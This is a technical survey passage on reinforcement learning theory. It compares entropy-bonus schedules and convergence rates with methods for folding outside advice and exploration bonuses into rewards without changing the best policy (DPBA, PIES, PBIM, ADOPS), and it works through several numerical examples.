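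Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, measured that slowdown for the plainest method. The agent stores a preference θ(a) for each action in each state, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ(a)). In a problem with one state, each update is

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a)(r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the action's reward, r̄ is the policy's average reward and η is the learning rate. With K actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform start and η = 0.4, the loss after t updates is at most 5K²/t. Mei and colleagues also proved that this method cannot beat the 1/t rate. The factor π(a) explains why. Once the agent rarely takes a bad action, the updates barely lower its preference for that action. (The same factor is behind the very slow escape from a policy that almost never takes the best action, which *Global Convergence of Policy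 Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes.)

Mei and colleagues proved that training with an entropy bonus at a fixed τ converges linearly, meaning that the distance to the best policy for the combined reward shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. The factor depends on the policy, and it can be very close to 1 when τ is small. For example, with two actions whose rewards differ by 0.2, the remaining error in the preferences near the end of training halves about every 80 updates at τ = 0.1, but only about every 950,000 updates at τ = 0.02.

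Natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update, removes the troublesome factor π(a). Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, analysed it with an entropy bonus. In each update, the new probability of an action is proportional to

π(a | s)^(1 − ητ/(1 − γ)) × exp(ηQ(s, a)/(1 − γ)).

The exponent on the old probability is below 1, so every update weakens the agent's old preferences, and a larger τ weakens them faster. For any learning rate η up to (1 − γ)/τ, the agent comes within ε of the best combined value after about log(1/ε)/(ητ) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving τ at a fixed learning rate doubles the number of updates.

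A method can converge faster but to a worse policy. Cen and colleagues plotted both methods on three slot-machine arms that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and both converged faster at τ = 1 than at τ = 0.1. But the policy they approach at τ = 1 earns 0.20 less per pull than the best arm, compared with 0.027 less at τ = 0.1.

### Two actions and two weights

Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 0.8. The agent uses natural policy gradient with η = 1 and γ = 0. It starts with a bad habit and picks the better action just under 5% of the time. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the better action's probability divided by the worse action's, which is −3 at the start. Cen and colleagues' update then becomes

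ℓ ← (1 − τ)ℓ + 0.2,

and the agent loses 0.2/(1 + e^ℓ) of task reward per choice. With τ = 0.1, ℓ settles at 2, and with τ = 0.02 it settles at 10. Without the bonus it rises by 0.2 per update for ever.

| Updates | Loss at τ = 0.1 | Loss at τ = 0.02 | Loss with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.0029 | 0.0013 |
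| 100 | 0.024 | 0.00005 | 0.00000001 |
| No limit | 0.024 | 0.000009 | 0 |

The agent with the larger weight does best for about 20 updates because it loses the bad habit fastest, but then it stops improving. The agent with the smaller weight leads briefly, and from the 29th update the agent without a bonus is ahead of both. A designer who has to stop after 10 updates should therefore choose the larger weight, and one who can run 100 should choose no bonus.

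### Lowering the weight during training

A designer wants the larger weight early and the smaller one late. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) works out how fast the weight may fall. In the paper's problem, an agent steers a randomly disturbed system to keep the total cost low until the system leaves a given region. The policy changes continuously, as natural policy gradient does in the limit of tiny updates. The running time s corresponds to the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

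For finitely many actions and a decreasing weight τ_s, their bound on the task loss is, up to a constant, the sum of three terms. Let M(u) = exp(∫₀ᵘ τ_r dr), the exponential of the total weight applied up to time u.

- The first term, 1/∫₀ˢ M(u) du, is what remains of the starting policy's error.
- The second is a lag. It is the average amount by which earlier weights exceeded the current one, with each time u counted in proportion to M(u), so recent times count most.
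- The third, τ_s, is the bias at the current weight.

With τ_s = 1/(1 + s), M(u) is 1 + u, and the three terms are 1/(s + s²/2), s/((s + 1)(s + 2)) and 1/(1 + s). At s = 100 they are 0.0002, 0.0097 and 0.0099, so the starting policy hardly matters, and the lag and the bias are about equal. The total falls as 1/s. This rate holds at every time after s = 1, so the designer does not have to fix the length of the run in advance. Sethi and colleagues also proved that a constant weight of 1/S gives an error proportional to 1/S by time S, but that choice requires knowing S, and the bias remains if training continues.

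In the two-action problem, the corresponding schedule uses τ = 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. The first update erases the starting habit, and after k updates ℓ is 0.1(k + 1). The loss is 0.050 after 10 updates and 0.022 after 20, which is lower than in every column of the table. After 40 updates it is 0.0033, higher than for the agent with no bonus, because the lag makes ℓ grow only half as fast. Erasing the habit does no harm here because the agent knows the exact rewards. An agent that had learned its preferences from experience would lose useful preferences too.

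The guarantee for this schedule fails when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, because the best policy may then require one exact angle. As the policy concentrates on a narrower range of angles, its KL divergence from a reference that spreads over all angles can grow in proportion to 1/τ. This growth multiplies the first two terms of the bound by 1/τ_s. With τ_s = 1/(1 + s), the lag term becomes s/(s + 2), which approaches 1 instead of 0.

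Sethi and colleagues therefore use the slower schedule τ_s = 1/√(1 + s). The lag term is then about 1/(2√s), and the total error falls as (ln s)^α/√s. This rate assumes that the bias at weight τ is at most a constant times τ(ln(1/τ))^α. They verify this with α = 1 for smooth problems in which each state has a single best action inside the allowed range, and for problems with a one-dimensional action and quadratic costs. Without this assumption, they still prove that the error goes to zero, but not how fast.

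A schedule can be too fast because the policy reflects roughly the last 1/τ units of running time, and lag stays small only if the weight changes little over that window. At s = 10,000, the square-root schedule has a weight of 0.01 and a window of 100 units, over which the weight changes by about 0.5%. The faster schedule ln(1 + s)/(1 + s) has a window of about 1,100 units, over which the weight changes by about a tenth. Sethi and colleagues calculate that their bound falls only as 1/ln s under this faster schedule. A schedule can also be too slow. With 1/(1 + s)^(1/4), the weight at s = 10,000 is still 0.1, and the bias dominates.

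The best decay speed also depends on the length of the run. Sethi and colleagues computed their bound for schedules of the form 1/(1 + s)^b and found that the best b was still changing at the longest run they could compute. If the designer knows the run length S in advance, a constant weight of ln(S + 1)/S has a better guarantee for continuous actions, (ln S)^(α + 1)/S. With S = 10,000 and α = 1, this is 0.0085, compared with 0.092 for the square-root schedule, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that the constant weight would do better in a given problem.

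With finitely many actions, Sethi and colleagues' formula for training without any entropy also gives an error of order 1/s, so annealing does not improve the guaranteed rate. With continuous actions, the constant in that formula is generally infinite, and the bonus makes the proof possible.

### How fast the bias really falls

The rates above assume a bias roughly proportional to τ, but in the two-action problem, the final loss fell by a factor of about 2,600, from 0.024 to 0.000009, when τ fell by a factor of 5. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that such a fast drop is typical of problems with finitely many states and actions. Let g be the smallest amount of return that an agent can lose by taking one wrong action and then behaving optimally. The bias falls as e^(−g/τ), up to powers of 1/τ,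 and a lower bound of the same form shows that this estimate is tight.

Their proof uses the fact that natural policy gradient, started at the reference policy and run without a bonus for time 1/τ, arrives exactly at the best policy for the entropy-regularised problem with weight τ. In the two-action problem with a uniform start, ℓ rises by 0.2 per unit of time, so at time 1/τ it reaches 0.2/τ, the value at which a bonus with weight τ would have held it. Lowering the weight therefore moves the best policy along the same path that an agent without a bonus would follow.

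This weakens the case for using entropy to speed up natural policy gradient. The guarantee available to Cen and colleagues for the method without entropy required a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, far more than with the bonus. Müller and Cayci prove that the error without entropy falls as e^(−gηk) after k updates, up to powers of k. With a constant τ chosen to suit the run length, their bound with entropy falls only as e^(−√(gηk/2)). For g = 0.2, η = 1 and 1,000 updates, the exponents are −200 and −10. Entropy can still help early on, as in the table, and it helps plain policy gradient, which cannot converge faster than 1/t by itself.

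The exponential estimate also means that a designer can stop the decay at a small positive weight. In the two-action problem, a τ of g/10 leaves a loss of less than 0.005% of g. But g is usually unknown, and it can be much smaller than the rewards. In the goal-and-loop problem, where the goal pays 1 and γ = 0.9, one lap only delays the goal, so g is 0.1. If entropy is the only bonus and τ = 0.1, the best policy takes another lap 35% of the time and loses 0.05 of task value. At τ = 0.02, it takes another lap 0.7% of the time and loses 0.0007. With γ = 0.99, g is 0.01, and the weight has to be about ten times smaller for the same effect.

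A designer who does not know the gap g can rely only on the linear bound. The two estimates are compatible because the exponential estimate describes a fixed problem as τ falls, while the linear bound covers the worst problem at a given τ. In a one-step choice between two actions, the loss is at most 0.28τ for any gap, since a smaller gap makes mistakes more common but reduces the loss from each one.

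Designers can also remove the remaining randomness at the end by having the agent always take its most probable action. Future entropy bonuses add between 0 and γτ log A/(1 − γ) to the value of an action. If the upper bound is less than g, the bonuses cannot raise a wrong action's value above the best action's, and the final policy is optimal for the task.

The bonus can still affect the final policy even when τ goes to zero. If several policies are equally good at the task, Müller and Cayci show that the limit is the one closest to the reference policy. With a uniform reference, that is the one with the most discounted entropy over the whole run. The agent therefore need not choose evenly among equally good actions, because it favours those that lead to states where several actions are again equally good. This preference does not reduce the task reward.

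### Where the assumptions fail

All of these rates assume exact gradients, and most also assume a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. Real agents estimate values from samples. Cen and colleagues show that with estimated values, training converges as before until it reaches an error floor proportional to the error in the estimates.

Neural networks also share parameters between states, so an update in one state changes the policy in others. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the fixed-τ result to policies whose preferences are weighted sums of given features. Convergence is again linear, up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values, but it requires extra conditions on the features and on which states the agent visits. The result does not cover deep networks.

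Exact gradients also avoid the problem exploration bonuses are meant to solve, because they include the correct value of every action, even one the agent has never tried. The theorems therefore explain how entropy helps an agent optimise when it already has this information, but they explain little about how it discovers a rare reward. An entropy bonus makes individual choices more random but does not direct the agent towards places it hasn't seen. In a corridor with 20 left-or-right choices, where any mistake sends the agent back to the start, a randomly acting agent gets through about once in a million attempts. MBIE-EB, the count-based algorithm, would instead plan a route to the first untried action.

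*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under a particular annealing scheme, both the policy and the probability distribution of its returns converge as the temperature τ goes to zero. The result gives no convergence rate, so a designer cannot use it to calculate how small τ must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

### Weights that respond to the policy

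Many agents adjust τ by feedback instead of following a fixed schedule. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for tasks such as robot control, popularised this approach. As *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes it, the designer sets a target entropy and the algorithm adjusts the weight to keep the policy's entropy close to it. *FLAG* (2026) uses the same rule for a newer type of policy. It changes the weight, α, in the direction that reduces α(H − H_target), where H is the policy's entropy, so α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random.

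Under this rule, the weight settles at whatever value maintains the target entropy, so the bonus does not fade to zero and the policy stays random however long it trains. In the two-action problem, a target entropy of 0.1 keeps τ at about 0.05 and the loss at about 0.004 per choice. Preservation in the limit therefore does not apply unless the designer also lowers the target.

The rule can also reduce the weight too early. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) compares it with a new schedule on Humanoid-v5, a simulated walking robot. SAC's rule initially dropped the temperature quickly, which made the policy almost deterministic, and the policy had to readjust when the temperature rose again. The new schedule only lowers the temperature, slowly while rewards vary a lot and faster once the return stabilises. This fits the lag term in Sethi and colleagues' bound, since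 the weight should not fall faster than the policy can follow. However, the new schedule sets its pace from measurements taken during training instead of a formula in s.

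## Fading outside advice compared with rewriting it as a potential

Entropy bonuses and count bonuses need no knowledge of the task. Often, however, a person or another program has information about it, such as that the goal lies to the south-east, and can reward the agent for acting on it. Such advice can change the best policy, as it did for the bicycle. The designer can reduce the weight of the advice to zero over time, or can rewrite the advice as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight.

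Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, tried both remedies. They wanted a method that accepts any reward function as advice, leaves the best policy unchanged, and speeds up learning when the advice is good, meaning it rewards the best actions more often than others. An ordinary potential cannot represent every reward function. A person can easily reward an agent for moving right or down, but will struggle to assign each state a number so that the differences between states produce the same reward. For many rewards, no such numbers exist.

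### Learning a potential from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), in which the agent learns the potential from the advice while it learns the task. This potential, Φ(s, a), has a value for each action in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and takes a′ there, it moves Φ(s, a) a little towards

−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

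where A is the advice reward. On top of the task reward, it receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The minus sign in front of A makes the shaping reward match the advice. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward is A(s, a) on average. The agent ends up collecting the advice itself, which is exactly the kind of reward that can change the best policy.

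Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless argued that the best policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero everywhere. A potential that depends on the action shifts the agent's estimate of each action by −Φ(s, a). Because this shift differs between actions, Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) had required the agent to add the potential back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues took the potential in this shift to be its starting value, so if it started at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back.

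Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake by adding up the shaping rewards from the step where the agent makes its choice. As with a fixed potential, all the potentials cancel except the one at that step, so the shift is the current potential. The starting potential is correct only for the first choice in all of training.

The test used a two-by-two grid where reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.3. The advice was deliberately bad and paid 1 for every move away from the goal. DPBA never settled on the best policy, even when the initial rate of random actions was raised from 10% to 30% or 50%, because the combined reward makes avoiding the goal worth more than reaching it. From a cell next to the goal, stepping into the goal is worth 1. Repeatedly stepping away and coming back earns 1 on every other step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10.

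The problem did not appear in the earlier experiments because they used only good advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested DPBA on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice that rewarded moves right and down, and on cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both experiments and confirmed that an agent using DPBA learned faster than one without advice.

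### Why the corrected version learned more slowly

The fix is to add the current potential back, so that the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In the small grid, this version found the best policy even with bad advice. But when the advice rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent learned more slowly than one that received no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues explain this by a difference in timing. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The agent's Q estimate contains shaping rewards from earlier, less negative potentials, while the correction adds the latest and most negative one, so it subtracts more than the shaping has added so far.

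In a small example, two actions both end the episode and earn no task reward, and the advice gives a reward of 1 for one of them. The agent uses the learning rates that Behboudian and colleagues chose for this method with good advice, 0.2 for Q and 0.1 for the potential Φ. After n tries of the advised action, its Q estimate is 1 − 2(0.9)ⁿ + (0.8)ⁿ and its potential is (0.9)ⁿ − 1. The agent chooses by their sum, (0.8)ⁿ − (0.9)ⁿ, which is −0.10 after one try, −0.27 after six and −0.11 after twenty, while the action's true value is 0. The untried action is still at 0, so the agent avoids the advised action until its Q estimate rises enough to nearly cancel the negative potential.

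### Two value functions and a falling weight

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and, separately, Φ from the advice, with the same update as in DPBA. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − βΦ(s, a).

Φ adds up the negative of the advice, so −Φ(s, a) is the discounted advice that the agent can expect after taking a in s. The agent therefore considers where the advice leads over many steps. The weight β, which the paper writes as ξ, starts at 1 and falls by 1/C at the end of each episode until it reaches zero, so the advice influences the agent for C episodes.

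As with Szita and Lőrincz's OIM, keeping the two values separate means the agent has no old advice to unlearn when β reaches zero. The advice still affects Q, though, because Sarsa's estimates reflect the policy the agent is following, and during the fade that policy partly follows the advice. If the advice has led to poor actions, Q will underrate the actions that came just before them until the agent has tried those earlier actions again.

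After C episodes, the PIES agent is an ordinary Sarsa agent, so the guarantee for Sarsa applies to it however good or bad the advice was, as long as the agent keeps exploring.

In the two-by-two grid, bad advice can change the best action next to the goal only while β is above about 0.83. Stepping into the goal has a task value of 1. Stepping away and then going straight to the goal has a task value of 0.3², or 0.09, and earns advice worth at most 1.10. With accurate estimates, the agent therefore steps away only if 0.09 + 1.10β is more than 1. This condition holds only in the first episode with C = 5, and in the first nine episodes with C = 50. If the agent has never reached the goal, its Q estimates are all zero, so the advice determines its action even when β is tiny.

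### How Behboudian and colleagues chose C

Behboudian and colleagues tried four values of C for each problem and kept the one with the best learning curve.

| Problem | Advice | Values of C tried | Best C | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | Bad | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 × 2 grid | Good | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 × 20 grid | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Cart-pole | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 | 30 |

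PIES found the best policy in the four-cell grid with either good or bad advice. Good advice made it only slightly faster there, since an agent without advice also needs very few episodes. In the larger grid and in cart-pole, where only good advice was tested, PIES learned faster than both the agent without advice and the corrected DPBA.

The weakness is that choosing C required knowing how good the advice was. Behboudian and colleagues say they set the speed of the fade according to the quality of the advice, because a small C removes bad advice sooner and a large C makes good advice last longer. In the small grid, the best values were the smallest and largest they tried, so the true best values may lie further apart. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to pick one C for both cases. Behboudian and colleagues show only the best C for each kind of advice, so their results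 don't show how much worse the wrong one would perform.

They also tuned the learning rates separately for each agent. In cart-pole, the learning rate for Q was 0.2 for PIES and 0.1 for the agent without advice. The results therefore show each method at its best, and a designer who cannot tune this way should expect smaller gains.

### Learning how far to trust the advice

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed schedule with a choice that the agent makes before each episode between following Q, which it learns from the task reward, and Φ, which it learns from the advice. They treat this choice as a two-armed bandit problem in which the reward is the episode's task return.

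An ordinary method for slot machines can get stuck here because it assumes each arm's average payment stays the same, while the return from following Q improves as the agent learns. Satsangi and Behboudian demonstrate this with one arm that always pays 0.5 on average and another that starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each pull, up to a limit. When the limit is 0.95, pulling the rising arm 1,000 times earns about 900, against 500 for the steady arm. But the rising arm is worse for its first 50 pulls, so a method that mostly pulls the arm with the best average so far stops choosing it.

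They propose three rules that allow for improvement:

- **Lazy PIES** follows Q or the advice with equal probability until the average return from the advice falls below the average from Q, then drops the advice for good.
- **Racing PIES** also alternates at random, but it predicts the future returns of both arms with small neural networks whose predictions can only rise. It drops the advice once an optimistic estimate for the advice is below a pessimistic estimate for Q.
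- **UCB-PIES** follows whichever arm has the higher optimistic estimate, so it can lean towards good advice instead of splitting its episodes equally.

Lazy PIES and Racing PIES never drop Q. Satsangi and Behboudian tested the rules on a 20 by 20 grid, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. Good advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, sped up learning under all three rules. Advice that rewarded moves in the opposite directions distracted UCB-PIES and Racing PIES slightly, while Lazy PIES dropped it from the start.

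A third kind of advice led to a nearby corner that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The corner is worth about 3 after penalties for the 20 steps it takes to get there. The goal is worth about 96, but an agent that wanders until the limit of 2,000 steps loses 200, so the corner looks very attractive early on. A simple rule that usually chose the arm with the better record kept following this advice. UCB-PIES and Racing PIES both found the goal, but UCB-PIES was no faster than an agent without advice.

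In cart-pole, the learner was a neural network, and the advice rewarded it for copying a nearly trained agent. All three rules beat learning without advice, and UCB-PIES was the fastest. An agent using UCB-PIES, the only rule tested on the video game Pong, also learned that game in fewer episodes than an agent without advice.

The theory behind Racing PIES and UCB-PIES assumes that each arm's expected return never falls as the agent pulls it, and that pulling one arm does not change the return of the other. The second assumption conflicts with the aim of the method, because following the advice is meant to teach Q something. Satsangi and Behboudian call their assumptions strong and say that the confidence estimates could be better. Their results show that an agent can do without knowing the quality of the advice. They did not compare any of the rules with PIES on a fixed schedule, so it is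 unclear how much the agent gains over a designer who guesses a moderate C.

### Potentials that change during training

DPBA went wrong because its potential depended on the action. Potentials that depend on the state and the time do not have this problem. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the best policy stays the same under a shaping reward of

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The result also holds for several agents that learn together. Any set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone is still such a set after the designer adds the shaping reward. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing potential cannot be replaced by a clever choice of initial estimates.

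The potential added on entering a state cancels against the one subtracted on leaving it only if the potential keeps the value it had when the agent arrived. Multiplying the whole potential-based reward by a falling weight βₜ leaves a small difference in the total, because the step into a state adds its potential at the old weight and the step out subtracts it at a slightly lower one. With potentials of at most 100, γ = 0.99 and a linear fade over a million steps, these differences add up to less than 0.01. Multiplying each potential by the weight at the time the agent arrived in the state avoids them entirely.

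Lidayan and colleagues take a Bayes-adaptive view in their theorem about potentials over the agent's whole history, so the state includes what the agent has learned so far. An exploration bonus then rewards the agent for moving to a better state of knowledge.

The theorem, as Bahrpeyma summarises it, requires a potential that is bounded and only rises. Suppose the potential is the number of rooms an agent has entered in a ten-room building, in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.99, entering the fourth room adds 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 to the reward, and each further step without a new room subtracts 0.04. Once the agent has entered all ten rooms, every step subtracts 0.1 whatever the agent does, so the extra reward no longer affects which policy is best. A potential that only rises and has an upper limit can't keep rising by noticeable amounts for ever, so the bonus fades by itself, at a time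 that depends on when the agent finds the last room. The number of different pictures an agent has seen on a noisy television has no useful upper limit, so it is not a suitable potential.

### Repaying an exploration bonus at the end of the episode

Most exploration bonuses are designed as a stream of rewards without a potential function. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such a stream into potential-based form with a method called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). Let U be the discounted sum of all bonuses still to come in the episode. Each bonus then equals the current U minus γ times U at the next step, which is the shaping reward for the potential −U. Because the bonuses already have this form, the agent does not need to compute U. PBIM changes only the last step, where it subtracts every bonus the agent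 has received, each divided by the discount that has accumulated since.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. The charge at the third step is then 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, the charge is 0.81 × 2.35, or about 1.9, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses. At any later step, the discounted sum of the remaining bonuses minus the charge depends only on bonuses the agent has already received. The agent's current choice cannot change that sum, so the best policy stays the same.

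This argument holds only if the bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. Bonuses for novelty and prediction error meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its future actions have a lot of influence, does not.

Forbes and colleagues point out that delaying the penalty until the end of an episode is useful, because the agent pursues the bonuses for a while before it learns that they bring no overall gain. The large penalty can also mislead the agent, because the goal usually lies at the end of an episode too. Their normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from every bonus, so that the expected final penalty is zero.

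PBIM was tested in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the current state within the episode. This count resets each episode, so the bonus does not fade over training. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal, with the average episode length afterwards in brackets.

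| Bonus weight α and discount γ | Normalised PBIM | Plain bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.46 million (37.3) | 2.95 million (35.9) |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | 1.67 million (51.8) | 2.88 million (60.5) | Never |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | 1.26 million (51.2) | 6.07 million (62.0) | Never |

PBIM without normalisation learned the task only in the first setting. The plain bonus does worse in the lower rows because the agent can gain more from the bonus by waiting than it loses by delaying the goal. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and stands on a tile for the first time in the episode. If it waits one step, it loses 1 − γ by reaching the goal later and gains a bonus of α/2. In the first setting, it loses 0.01 and gains 0.0025. In the third, it loses 0.005 and gains 0.0125, so waiting increases its return, as it does for the next two steps.

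The agent without a bonus learned the task only in the first row, where its final episodes were the shortest. Each kind of bonus sped up learning there but led to a slightly longer final route. Fading the bonus might have removed some of that extra length. In the third setting, for example, waiting next to the goal is no longer worthwhile once α is below 0.01. Forbes and colleagues did not include a fading bonus in these tests. Their significance tests use the last 1,000 data points of training, which do not capture how much separately trained agents would differ.

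Forbes and colleagues also used Cliff Walking, where the agent must reach a goal at the far end of a cliff without falling off. The bonus was random network distillation (RND), which rewards prediction error. In such a simple world, the predictor would soon have made almost no errors and the bonus would have vanished, so they slowed down the predictor and multiplied the bonus by 1,000 to keep it well above zero. Over 10 runs, the agent with plain RND never reached the goal, while the agent with normalised PBIM did as well as one with no bonus. This shows that PBIM can neutralise a harmful bonus, but by design the experiment did not test a bonus that fades.

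In a longer version with 50 columns, where exploration matters more, normalised PBIM earned more than the agent without a bonus. Plain RND had no significant advantage over the agent without a bonus and got no further than column 42. None of the agents settled on a reliable route in 10,000 episodes.

### How much bonuses change behaviour

An agent's return alone is not enough to tell whether a bonus has changed how it acts. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on five grid worlds and compared where they spent their time under three kinds of bonus: a count bonus of 1/√N, an entropy bonus, and a curiosity bonus for failing to predict the effects of an action. It also combined each bonus with generalised reward matching (GRM), an extension of PBIM that can offset each bonus with a penalty after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode.

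Their measure of policy divergence adds up the differences between the shares of time that two agents spend on each tile. It is 0 if both agents divide their time among the tiles in the same way and 2 if they never visit the same tile. They always compared an agent with one trained without a bonus.

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
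| Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, but it brought the agent closer to the one trained without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. A high divergence was not always bad. In the empty room, the agent with the entropy bonus diverged a lot because it took a more direct route. In the small DoorKey world, the agent without a bonus failed to learn the task in 2 of 10 runs, so it is a poor standard for good behaviour. The study also did not compare two agents trained without a bonus, which would differ somewhat by chance.

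The effect on reward depended on how hard the goal was to find. In the four rooms, where an agent can learn the task without help, every bonus lowered the average reward except entropy with GRM. In a larger DoorKey world, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in 4 of 10 runs without GRM and 6 of 10 with it.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested a count bonus that shrinks by itself, but no bonus on a decay schedule. Agents trained with the count bonus still wandered off the best route at the end of training. The researchers expect that with enough time a shrinking bonus would lead to the same behaviour as no bonus. Their runs were plausibly too short for that. The paper gives several different run lengths, and its stated settings multiply to about 2 million frames. If an agent spread 2 million frames evenly over 200 states, it would visit each state 10,000 times, and the bonus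 would be down to 0.01 per step. At a weight of 1, which they used in the small DoorKey world, and with γ = 0.99, collecting 0.01 at every step is worth 1 in total, as much as reaching the goal.

### A fading bonus in Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the only one of these experiments on rewritten exploration bonuses that had a fading bonus as a baseline. The agents received the RND bonus and played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points.

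With PBIM, agents in this game soon learned to stand still and never scored. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the penalty at the end multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10¹⁹. In a DoorKey episode of the maximum length, 640 steps, the factor is only about 600. GRM did best when it applied the penalty for each bonus after a single step, but it still scored significantly less than plain RND.

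For the fading baseline, Forbes and colleagues applied the linear PIES schedule directly to the weight of the bonus. The weight started at 1, fell by 1/15,000 per training iteration and reached zero halfway through the run. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. Its final score was lower than plain RND's, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059, with 20 runs of each).

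Forbes and colleagues instead propose action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes the bonus only when it would alter whether an action looks worse than the agent's current policy. The agent estimates the task value and the bonus value separately. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If the action is at least as good for the task, but the bonuses would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus.

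For example, suppose the current policy is worth 5 in task reward and 2 in bonuses. An action is worth 4.8 in task reward, earns a bonus of 1 now and leads to discounted bonuses of 1.7 later. The action's total is 7.5, compared with 7 for the policy, even though the action is worse for the task. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 1 to just under 0.5, which brings the total to just under 7. If that bonus had been 0.3, the total would have been 6.8 and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

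The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy holds even if episodes never end or bonuses depend on later actions. It requires accurate values and assumes that training never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing a single action. Because value estimates are poor early in training, a variant of the method gives the corrections a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the run, while the bonus stays at full strength.

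ADOPS and its variant both scored significantly higher than the fading bonus, and the variant also scored higher than plain RND (p = 0.038). The variant's corrections reach full strength only at the end of the run, so the agent never trains for long under the reward to which the guarantee applies. The variant's higher score is evidence that the agent plays better, but not that it has found the best policy.

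Forbes and colleagues conclude that a fading bonus can preserve the best policy or help the agent explore, but that doing both at once is difficult. However, they tested only one schedule, and another of their results suggests that it started too high, since the agent learned faster when they halved the starting weight of the bonus in the variant of ADOPS. They suspect that the fading agent did well early on because its weight passed through better values as it fell. A fade that started lower, or reached zero later, might have preserved more of the agent's score.

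## Experiments that vary the decay rate

Forbes and colleagues tried only one schedule in Montezuma's Revenge. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) compared many decay rates on two small tasks. In one, looking for new places leads the agent to the reward, while in the other, the agent has to stop exploring to score well.

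### DeepSea and Hallway

DeepSea, an existing benchmark task, is a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. The goal in the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the best possible return is 0.99. With N = 10, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal about once in a thousand episodes, and until then it learns only that moving right is penalized. An exploration bonus draws the agent toward the goal, because the goal is in the corner the agent reaches least often.

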